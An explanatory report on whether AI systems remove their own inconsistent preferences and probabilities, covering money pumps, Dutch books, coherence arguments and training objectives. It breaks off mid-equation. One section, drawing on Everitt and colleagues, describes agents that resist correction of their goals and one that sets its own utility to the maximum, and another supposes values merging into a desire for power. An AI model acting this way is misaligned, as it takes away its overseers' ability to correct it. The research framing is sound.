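# Whether scaling, reasoning training and reflection lead AI systems to repair their own inconsistencies

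## What an inconsistency is in a language model, and what repairing one would mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Such models answer questions, choose between options and estimate probabilities, and their answers are sometimes inconsistent. A model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or give different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. Some of these inconsistencies go away, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is the model's own attempts to correct them, the training its developers give it, or its size.

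Decision theorists call a set of preferences or beliefs coherent when its members together satisfy the axioms of utility theory or the laws of probability. An inconsistency is one particular failure of coherence.

### Preferences and probabilities that fit together

Researchers infer a model's preferences from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two short descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and asked which they would prefer. The models could reply only with the letter. One description was "You receive a pet parrot"; another was "AIs gain the legal right to own property". A model that picks the parrot in most repetitions counts as preferring it, whether or not the model has feelings about the options.

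A model's preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and pool the answers, so a model that always answers "A", whichever outcome is listed first, chooses each outcome half the time and shows no preference between them. Completeness is hard to test because this even split fits indifference and a missing preference equally well.

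A model's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If a model picks a parrot over a bicycle, the bicycle over a holiday, and the holiday over the parrot, its choices form a preference cycle.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. If a model ranks parrot, bicycle and holiday in that order, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and 1. The model with the cycle has no utility function, because the parrot's number would have to be both higher and lower than the holiday's.

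Consistency requires more when choices involve risk. If a model follows expected utility, it values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the parrot has a utility of 10 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of the parrot is worth 5, and a model that prefers this gamble to a sure outcome worth 7 violates expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility when its preferences satisfy four axioms. These are completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing the same third prospect into two gambles doesn't change which one the agent prefers) and continuity (no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs the other outcomes).

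A set of stated probabilities is consistent, or coherent, when a single probability distribution agrees with all of them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a simple example of a violation, a 90% probability of rain alongside a 60% probability of no rain. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, report a subtler one from stock forecasts. A model put the chance of a small fall at 0.4000, the chance of a small rise at 0.3833, and the chance of one or the other at 0.8167. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two.

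Someone can profit from such a gap by buying the two separate bets from the model and selling it the combined bet, all at the model's prices. They keep 3.34 cents per dollar of payout, whatever the stock does. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent.

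### What a money pump shows

The counterpart for preferences is the money pump. Suppose a shopping agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and will pay a dollar to swap any of these fruits for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays a dollar to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again and three dollars less, and the seller can repeat the cycle.

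The cycle can therefore cost the agent money, but the agent may not get rid of it, because it can often avoid the loss without doing so. An agent that looks ahead sees that it would accept the third trade, so taking the pear means ending with the apple and three dollars less. It prefers the quince to that, so it stops after one trade, with its preferences still circular. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* describes the long-standing objections to money-pump arguments in the same way, as showing how to avoid exploitation without resolving the irrationality behind it.

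Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a pump that also works on an agent with foresight. The seller first offers to let the agent keep its apple for a dollar. If the agent refuses, the seller offers the pear, and if it refuses again, the seller offers a choice between the quince and keeping the apple for free. The agent foresees that it would take the quince at the last step and therefore the pear at the step before. It prefers the apple, even at a dollar, to the pear, so it pays for something it could have kept for free. This is a good argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, but it holds the agent's preferences constant throughout, so it has no bearing on whether a real agent would revise them.

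That step requires more of the agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, lists roughly four conditions. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The likely loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must move the agent toward coherence, rather than lead it to conclude that losing the money is fine because each trade was good. And the agent must be able to change its own preferences. A language model that answers survey questions about parrots meets few of these conditions, since nobody trades against it and it loses nothing from its preference cycle.

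### What training rewards

Whether a language model can change its own preferences depends on where they are stored. Its preferences, like its other dispositions, are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for any given text. Developers set the weights in stages.

A language model is first pretrained on a huge body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing, at each position, the likelihood of the actual next token given all the tokens before it (Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)). In effect, the model is rewarded for predicting what people wrote. People contradict each other, and *Are language models rational?* raises the worry that a model which captures incoherent text properly should end up with incoherent beliefs. It also gives a reply, that even conflicting evidence is evidence about one world, and the world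 is coherent. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Its probabilities for the next token always add up to one, but they apply to tokens and not to propositions, so the chances it states for rain and for no rain need not add up to one.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts with good responses and trains it to reproduce them. In preference tuning, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the assistant to give the kind of answer these judges prefer, often using a separate reward model trained to imitate their verdicts. In the system card it published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a written constitution. The judges can be inconsistent too.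 When DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a model as judge to build 66,000 preference pairs, it asked for each verdict four times with the two answers in random order, because their position affected the judge's choice.

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning and then an answer, and a program checks the answer. For each question, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts and scored them on the final answer and the required format, but not on the reasoning itself. It then adjusted the weights to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Even though the reasoning wasn't scored, the model began to check its work and try alternatives, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that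 of the three kinds of post-training, fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and training against a checking program teaches judgment.

All of this works through training pressure, the push on the weights that arises when an output raises the loss (the measure of prediction error) or lowers the reward. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard objectives each score one response to one prompt, whereas consistency is a relation between responses to several prompts. A model that says yes to a question and no to its rewording gets two separate scores, and neither depends on whether the answers agree. If the question has a checkable answer, rewarding that answer under both wordings also makes the responses agree. But some questions, such as a choice between a parrot and a property right, have no checkable answer. Consistency training adds a direct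 penalty for answering differently to prompts that should get the same answer.

### Within an answer, between conversations, between versions

Some inconsistencies occur within a single answer, as when a model gives both rain figures in one reply. The model then has all the information it needs to repair them, because each new token depends on all the text before it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example in which a model works through several lines of algebra, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts the problem again from the original equation.

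Separate conversations share no text in which a model could compare its answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next-day return, each in its own session. The answers were incoherent, though only slightly on average. When a single query listed all 14 events, the incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Chance explains little of the difference, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions.

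Chance explains more of the inconsistency in some models than in others. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked models in separate calls for the probability of a claim and for the probabilities needed to calculate it: that the claim's source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that it is true if the source is careless. The direct answer should equal the calculated one. For GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average gap between the two was the same size, about six percentage points near even odds. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Much of Gemini's gap persisted under every wording, so asking again would not remove that part.

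Versions of a model can also differ from one another. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and keeps variants such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The system card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 reports that its preferences differ somewhat from its predecessors', including a greater liking for creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 showed. Such a difference need not be a fault, but it matters here because an inconsistency can disappear between two versions without either having done anything to repair it.

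### Correcting an answer and repairing a system

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. When a user points out that 90% and 60% cannot both be right, the objection is added to the model's input text, and the model writes a better answer. Revising an answer within one conversation like this is self-correction. The next conversation starts from the same weights, without the objection or the better answer, so the same question can produce the same two numbers again.

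Self-repair also requires the system to notice its own inconsistency, treat it as a problem, and change something lasting about itself to remove it. This self-modification may change the weights, the standing instructions, a memory that carries over between conversations, or the training of a successor. An agent repairs itself in a small way if it notices that its two rain forecasts conflict and writes a rule into its permanent instructions so that the figures add up from then on. If its developer collects the corrected conversations and trains the next version on them, the weights change and the contradiction may disappear for good, but the developer made the repair, through training pressure. AI Impacts allows for this case by counting an AI's creators as an outside force that may push it toward coherence.

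Competition between systems could also reduce the inconsistency we observe. If customers drop forecasting models whose probabilities let others bet against them at a sure profit, the models still in use will be more coherent on average, even though no individual model has changed. A fall in the number of preference cycles from one year to the next could therefore come from self-repair, training or selection among models, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

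### Four views of what removes inconsistencies

On any of these views, no system can be guaranteed free of every inconsistency, because the number of combinations of answers to check grows exponentially with the number of questions. The views differ on what removes inconsistencies and to what extent.

On one view, a capable agent that cares about outcomes will notice how its contradictions hinder its goals and change itself to remove them. Because the motive comes from the agent's own goals, it should persist after training ends and extend to contradictions that nobody trained against.

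Others hold that training removes only the inconsistencies it penalizes, and that it does so whether or not the model detects them. On this view, even a very capable model can retain a contradiction that never raises its loss or lowers its reward.

A third expectation is that consistency comes with scale. Larger models trained on more data get more facts right and handle language more reliably, so their answers should come to agree with each other without any repair or any penalty for contradiction.

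The last view is that as systems become more capable, take on harder tasks and reason for longer, their remaining errors become less consistent. On this view, a larger share of their error comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from the same mistake each time. Researchers can call this share error-incoherence, and it rises even as the systems solve more problems.

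## The view that capable agents repair themselves

The claim that capable systems will remove their own inconsistencies is older than language models. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build a self-improving AI, made the claim in a 2007 talk and again in 2008, when he presented his paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He meant it to apply to any sufficiently powerful system, using any architecture of the time, from neural networks to theorem provers.

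### From having a goal to having a utility function

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts from a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system can change its own software or hardware. It has a strong reason to look for a faster algorithm, which would improve everything it does from then on. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would also last, and would be a disaster by its present standards. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to work out what its goal is.

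An early system's goal may be only implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro expects the system to make the goal explicit, because later versions will modify themselves too and need a clear statement of what to preserve. A system may also have competing goals. A chess robot that should play checkers as well has to decide how much each game matters, and it can do this by assigning numbers to outcomes, which gives it a utility function.

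Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, concedes that an AI with a complicated history won't necessarily obey the axioms of expected utility. He thinks it more persuasive to show what a system loses by breaking them. He defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example is someone whose preferences among San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley form a cycle, and who wastes time and energy driving from one to the next. According to Omohundro, a system with no vulnerabilities must behave like an expected-utility maximizer, so a system that keeps removing them moves toward that behaviour.

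Omohundro contrasts self-improvement with evolution, which removes irrational behaviour only in situations that actually occur. A bird once mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If the species had evolved around such bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. Competitors, similarly, exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A self-improving system can consider situations it has never met, so the view predicts that it will repair inconsistencies that nobody has ever penalized. He adds the condition that the system has this incentive "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

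Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), but begins with trades. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with. This is a loss whatever she thinks an orange is worth, as long as she values apples at all.

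In Yudkowsky's account, nobody needs to write down a utility function. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100. If the administrator has paid for the transplant and not the training, he can save more lives by moving the money. If he keeps making such changes until he can find no more, his spending will fit a consistent price per life, even if he finds it repugnant to think of one. A language model could perhaps do the same with its choices, without the explicit self-description that Omohundro expects. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but adds that people may be unable to see the faults that remain in a very powerful machine. That is a reason for observers to treat the machine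 as coherent, but it doesn't explain how the machine would become coherent.

### An assistant that overpays for a gym

Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, treats these arguments as descriptions of incentives. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she lists three ways they could affect a real system. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences. Its designers may have an incentive to make it more coherent, or a selection process that rewards success may make it so. And coherent agents may have an advantage over incoherent ones. Only the first is self-repair. Grace concentrates on it and expects the others to be similar, though she says she has not thought them through. They could differ in one important way, because designers have reason to fix the faults that harm their own interests, which may not be the faults that harm the agent's.

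Her example is Assistant-Bot, which makes purchases for its user. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Finally, it accepts a $1 discount in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. The $5 membership would have been at least as good, so the user loses $1 a week.

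Let *v* be the weekly value that Assistant-Bot places on the morning classes. The upgrade costs $2 more, so accepting it makes sense only if *v* is at least $2. The discount saves $1, so accepting it makes sense only if *v* is at most $1. No value of *v* satisfies both conditions. Assistant-Bot also prefers its user to have more money, and Grace argues that this preference gives it a reason to change its policy. If the policy comes from something like preferences, the natural way to change it is to change those preferences.

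### What self-repair requires

For Assistant-Bot to repair itself, it must detect the conflict between its preferences and judge it to be bad by its own standards. It must then choose which preference to change and be able to make the change last. It must also gain more from the repair than it loses. AI Impacts' list of conditions, described earlier, leaves out the choice between preferences, which is one of the harder steps.

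The conflict is hard to detect because each purchase looks reasonable by itself. To notice it, Assistant-Bot would need some tendency to compare the upgrade with the discount, and a record of both decisions if they came up in separate conversations. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* makes a similar point about Omohundro's argument, which assumes an AI that is already rational to a certain degree. Some AIs, such as those built by supervised learning, may never reach that degree. An image classifier, for example, can label the same dog differently in two photographs and have no process that looks for such mismatches.

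Even an agent that detects a conflict may not see it as a problem. Grace says in a footnote that it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform, by its own standards. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without objecting to either swap. Calling the result a loss relies on the agent's preference for more money and ignores its preferences about apples, although the agent itself hasn't ranked one above the other. By repeating such swaps in either direction, it can get from any sum of money to any other, so its preferences taken together imply that it doesn't care how much money it has. They therefore give it no more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

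People with slightly inconsistent preferences don't act as if they valued everything equally, and Grace guesses that incoherent creatures often want to reform. An AI would need a similar disposition, perhaps a habit of judging a series of trades by its final result. But that habit might make repair unnecessary. An agent that considers its decisions together can avoid losing from the trades without changing its preferences, much as asking for all the stock forecasts at once made Andrews and Sarkar's model nearly coherent without changing the model itself.

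Avoiding waste also doesn't determine which preference should change. Assistant-Bot could decide that the morning classes are worth $3, keep the $7 membership and refuse the discount. It could also decide that they are worth $1.50 and stay with the $5 membership. Both policies are consistent, but they leave the user with different memberships. Yudkowsky makes the same point about someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings. There are six consistent ways to rank the toppings, and his argument gives no reason to choose one over another. Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble its earlier self with less conflict. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on twelve than begin to want something unrelated. That seems plausible, but the agent could also settle on ten or fifteen and still be close to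 where it started, and the difference matters to anyone who trades with it.

Present language models have limited means of changing themselves, since their weights stay fixed in use. One commenter on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that what they pick up within a conversation is too weak to matter. Memory files and standing instructions can also make a change last, and experiments described later in this report let models rewrite theirs. Omohundro thinks barriers would not hold back a capable system for long. If it could not edit its own code, it might build other agents to do the computation differently or add a new layer of software on top of the old one.

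Finally, the repair has to be worth its cost. If Assistant-Bot needed $200 of computing to find and test a better set of preferences, saving $52 a year would take almost four years to cover it. A narrow rule against evening discounts on memberships with morning classes would cost almost nothing and stop this loss, but it would leave the conflicting valuations in place for the next purchase. So a system that weighs costs sensibly may keep many of its inconsistencies, especially those that never lose it money.

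Grace notes that humans, the obvious test case, have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In her example, the Allais paradox, many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. When an 89% chance of one million is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer the remaining 10% chance of five million to the remaining 11% chance of one million, which violates the independence axiom. Grace warns against concluding too much about AI from this, because the strength of the incentive to reform depends on how difficult reform is, and a computer may be better equipped for it than a brain.

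### Old values as special cases of simpler ones

An agent may be able to settle a conflict between two values without discarding either. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described what he called value systematization, in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who starts with separate convictions against lying, stealing and violence may become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about welfare and treats the old convictions as rules that usually promote it. That person can then use the broader value to decide cases where the old ones conflict, such as when a lie would prevent an injury.

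The process trades simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping existing values as they are. Utilitarians give simplicity so much weight that they accept conclusions most people reject. People also systematize some preferences more than others, and rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food. If training had rewarded an AI for curiosity, getting access to tools and stockpiling resources, it might combine these into a desire for power. Its values would then conflict less, but it might also lose some of the values its developers intended.

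Researchers who discussed the idea distinguished an explicit form from an implicit one. In the explicit form, the agent reasons about its values and arrives at a principle. In the implicit form, it resolves each conflict in favor of whichever value seems more important in the circumstances, and the decision gradually becomes part of how it understands the two values. Chess players similarly begin with fixed values for the pieces, then learn so many exceptions that a knight's worth depends on the rest of the position. Their judgments may conflict less, but the judgments also become more complicated. An agent could lose a preference cycle in this way without noticing that it had one, which would not be self-repair in the sense used here.

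Critics ask why a wish for simplicity would be strong enough to override the values it simplifies, since having no values would be simpler still. The usual answer is that unsystematic values leave many choices undefined, and a capable mind will see this as a defect. But people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, and an AI could do the same unless it had some further reason to treat the lack of a principle as a problem. Training may also favour simpler values because of how it adjusts the weights, but that would be an effect of training pressure. A model would be repairing itself only if it worked out which values best summarized its own and then acted to get those values into its weights.

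### Models that reason about their own goals

The argument has taken a new form with models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd imagines a future Anthropic agent, nicknamed SuperClaude, that is impressively useful for longer tasks and thinks a great deal while solving complex problems. Herd expects any system worth calling AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as generally capable as a person) to reason a lot about its top-level goals and subgoals. He compares assuming otherwise to expecting that an employee who wants to understand things and be useful will never think beyond the task in front of them. He also reports that expert colleagues found the idea unintuitive, for various reasons.

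SuperClaude has some limited long-term memory, and Herd says it needs only enough for its conclusions about its goals to have lasting effects. If he is right, such a system could detect conflicts and make lasting changes without anyone retraining it. He considers the results very hard to predict, because its reasoning is likely to lead far outside the situations its training covered. It might find that two of its goals conflict and decide that this does no harm, or settle the conflict in a way its developers would reject.

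Current reasoning models only partly support his premise. DeepSeek's model learned to check its work, which helped it reach the correct answers that earned reward, but it was not similarly rewarded for examining its goals. Herd suggests that researchers can study some of these questions in current models, and such experiments would be better evidence than intuitions on either side.

### Whether coherence predicts anything about behaviour

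Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground twitching maximizes the function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted the visit rather than fallen for a money pump. If every pattern of behaviour counts as coherent, the coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

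Grace replies that this is a point about what is possible, when the question is what is likely. She also argues that coherence depends on what goes on inside the agent. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. In the same way, a twitching creature whose real preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if an observer could easily invent a utility function for it.

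Grace's reply requires some way to identify an agent's preferences apart from its behaviour, and she admits that she has no clear test. She tentatively suggests checking whether an internal mechanism tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but this test again relies on behaviour. This is a practical problem for language models, because researchers infer their preferences mostly from their choices. Shah accepts the argument for systems that already care about fairly simple things, but denies that intelligence alone shows that a system cares about anything. Grace concludes only that weakly goal-directed systems face some pressure, of unknown strength, to become more goal-directed.

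Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* quotes several versions of the claim that a system must either act like an expected-utility maximizer or waste resources, and argues that the theorems cited for it don't establish it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and a later one by Leonard Savage that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, state when an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Neither theorem is about exploitation. The link to exploitation comes from money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of the crucial ones is probably false.

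The dispute depends on whether an agent may consider options it has already declined. Suppose an agent has no preference between a parrot and a holiday, and still has none if someone adds $10 to the parrot. It might swap the parrot and $10 for the holiday, then swap the holiday for the parrot alone, and so lose $10. It can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, even though its preferences are incomplete and it has no utility function.

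The same rule defeats the money pump described earlier for agents with foresight. In that pump, the agent pays a dollar to keep its apple because it foresees that it would otherwise end up with the pear. Under the rule, once it has refused the pear, it can't accept the quince, which it likes less than the pear. It therefore keeps the apple without paying, and its preferences remain circular. Defenders of the coherence arguments reply that avoiding losses hardly refutes those arguments, since a rock can't lose out either, because it has no preferences. But the agent with the apple does have preferences, and once it has found a policy that protects it, the threat of exploitation gives it no further reason to repair them.

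Another reply to the self-repair view is that values can depend on context. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* argues that perfectly rational agents can want different things in different contexts, and that this can happen even under selection for high performance. Grace accepts that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent and has no internal pressure to change. Its owner may still want to change it, after refusing to pay $13 for a red ball and then finding that the AI bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday.

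Contexts conflict when they draw on the same money or time, but the agent can settle each conflict with a local rule and never arrive at a single utility function for everything. This seems a more likely result of self-repair than the rational economic agent that Omohundro describes, since local rules take less effort and remove the losses the agent actually incurs.

### When an agent would refuse to change its goals

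Omohundro also argues that a system with a utility function will protect it, because the system can best achieve its present goals by continuing to pursue them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved when this holds. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function or policy (its rule for choosing actions) it will have at the next step. It values an action at the utility expected from the next step plus γ times the value of what follows, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. They compare agents that apply this formula in different ways.

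| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present or its future policy | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | is indifferent to it |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent does best, by its own measure, if it adopts a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum of 1. Its total value is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 permanently. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, because it doesn't expect a modification to change how it acts. The realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because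 it foresees that it would then stop trying to win at chess.

For realistic agents, they prove that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster. If developers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction, and if they meant it to keep learning its values, it will have an incentive to stop.

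Goal preservation has exceptions. Omohundro mentions an agent that deters attackers by adding a desire for retribution to its utility function and letting them see it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this to cooperation, bargaining, promises and resistance to blackmail. For instance, an AI that wants only paperclips might promise to look after its programmers' welfare, and realize that it would later break the promise unless it changed what it wanted. Such changes help the agent deal with others, but they need not make its values more consistent.

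The theorems of Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that has a utility function from the start, so they don't cover an agent with a preference cycle. The reasoning behind them still creates a problem for self-repair. To break the cycle of parrot, bicycle and holiday, an agent must give up one of its three preferences. If it reverses its preference for the holiday over the parrot, it will later choose the parrot over the holiday, which is worse by its present preference. The same is true of the other two, so an agent that judges the future by its present preferences has an objection to every possible repair. Omohundro avoids this by having the system clarify its goals before it protects them. That works if there is already a fact about what the agent wants underneath the cycle, but otherwise clarifying its goals means changing them.

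An agent can fix inconsistent beliefs without this difficulty. When it corrects two probabilities that can't both be right, its goals stay the same, and it usually gets better at achieving them. So if capable agents do repair themselves, they should be more likely to fix their probabilities and their mistakes in carrying out plans than to fix conflicts among the things they value.

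## The view that training removes only the inconsistencies it penalizes

Unlike self-repair, training can remove a contradiction that the model never detects. How this works is easiest to see with beliefs, where every question has a correct answer.

### Two forecasts and one truth

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.6. Its developer scores each forecast by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The table compares these forecasts with a coherent pair.

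| Rain, no rain | Total loss if it rains | Total loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.60 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair has a total loss 0.045 lower whichever outcome occurs. If we plot the two forecasts as a point, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The total loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The nearest point on the line to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45). The move there is at right angles to the line, so by Pythagoras's theorem it reduces the loss by its squared length, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, for both outcomes.

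De Finetti proved the general result for squared error, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended the argument to other measures of inaccuracy. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. Under any such rule, each incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible case, and no alternative to a coherent set does at least as well in every case. A rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. For example, someone who thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. The logarithmic loss used in pretraining is also proper, so the result covers it.

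The total penalty for the two forecasts is the sum of a separate score for each event. (*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the domination result to scoring rules that aren't sums of this kind.) The sum has no term for disagreement between the forecasts, but training on both still reduces the disagreement because it fits them to the same weather. Suppose the forecasts are 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather, and each training step moves them a fifth of the way to the outcome. If it rains, 0.7 rises to 0.76 and 0.6 falls to 0.48. If it stays dry, 0.7 falls to 0.56 and 0.6 rises to 0.68. In both cases the forecasts' sum drops from 1.30 to 1.24, and its excess over 1 keeps shrinking by a fifth at each step.

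Now suppose the training questions cover only rain, and the evidence raises that forecast from 0.7 to 0.9. The forecast for no rain, which starts at 0.6, can change only through weights that both answers use. If the answers share no weights, it stays at 0.6 and the total rises to 1.5. If the shared weights represent negation well enough that every gain for rain is an equal loss for no rain, it falls to 0.4, but the total is still 1.3. If the shared weights mainly represent the topic, so that any statement about rain becomes more likely, it might rise to 0.8, for a total of 1.7. A network could be more consistent if it worked out its answer about no rain from its answer about rain, but the loss doesn't directly reward this on a question that training never scores.

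### Preferences without a truth

There is no outcome against which to score a choice between a parrot and a bicycle, so post-training uses a reward instead. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's answers, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the old behaviour.

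Take one prompt x with two possible answers, a and b. At the best policy, moving a little probability from b to a brings no net gain. The move earns r(x, a) − r(x, b) per unit of probability, and it costs β times the difference between log(π/π_ref) for a and for b. Setting the two equal gives

log [π(a|x) / π(b|x)] = log [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] + [r(x, a) − r(x, b)] / β.

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the difference in reward between two answers, divided by β, adds to the log-odds the model started with. If the old model was evenly split between the parrot and the bicycle, β is 1, and the parrot's reward is one point higher, the new model picks the parrot 73% of the time.

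Within a single prompt, the reward works like a utility function, so it can't rank the answers in a cycle. If one prompt offers a parrot, a bicycle and a holiday, the differences in reward from parrot to bicycle, bicycle to holiday and holiday to parrot always add up to zero.

But when each pair has its own prompt, the formula applies to each prompt separately. A judge could give the parrot one more point than the bicycle in one prompt, the bicycle one more than the holiday in another, and the holiday one more than the parrot in a third. The best policy then chooses the favoured option in each prompt 73% of the time. Its preferences form a cycle, and any change that broke the cycle would lower its score.

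A judge that values the parrot equally in every prompt adds no cycle, but the base model may already have one. Suppose it prefers the parrot to the bicycle, the bicycle to the holiday and the holiday to the parrot, each with log-odds of 1. Rewards that add 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 change the log-odds to 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6, so the cycle remains. Rewards ten times as large would instead give 3, 3 and −3, and the model would rank the parrot first, the bicycle second and the holiday third. Post-training can therefore leave some of the base model's inconsistencies in place even when the reward is perfectly consistent. AI Impacts makes the related point that an AI's creators want its preferences to match their own, which makes the AI more coherent only if their preferences are more coherent than the AI's.

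The derivation assumes the model can set its answer to each prompt independently. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so training on one choice can improve or worsen another. Developers can also add the missing penalty through consistency training, and *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects that do this.

### When disagreement is the error

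Some learning methods penalize disagreement directly. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, a program compares its estimate of a situation with its estimate of the situation that follows. Suppose a chess program values a position at 0.8 and the next position at 0.5, both from the same player's side. The error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

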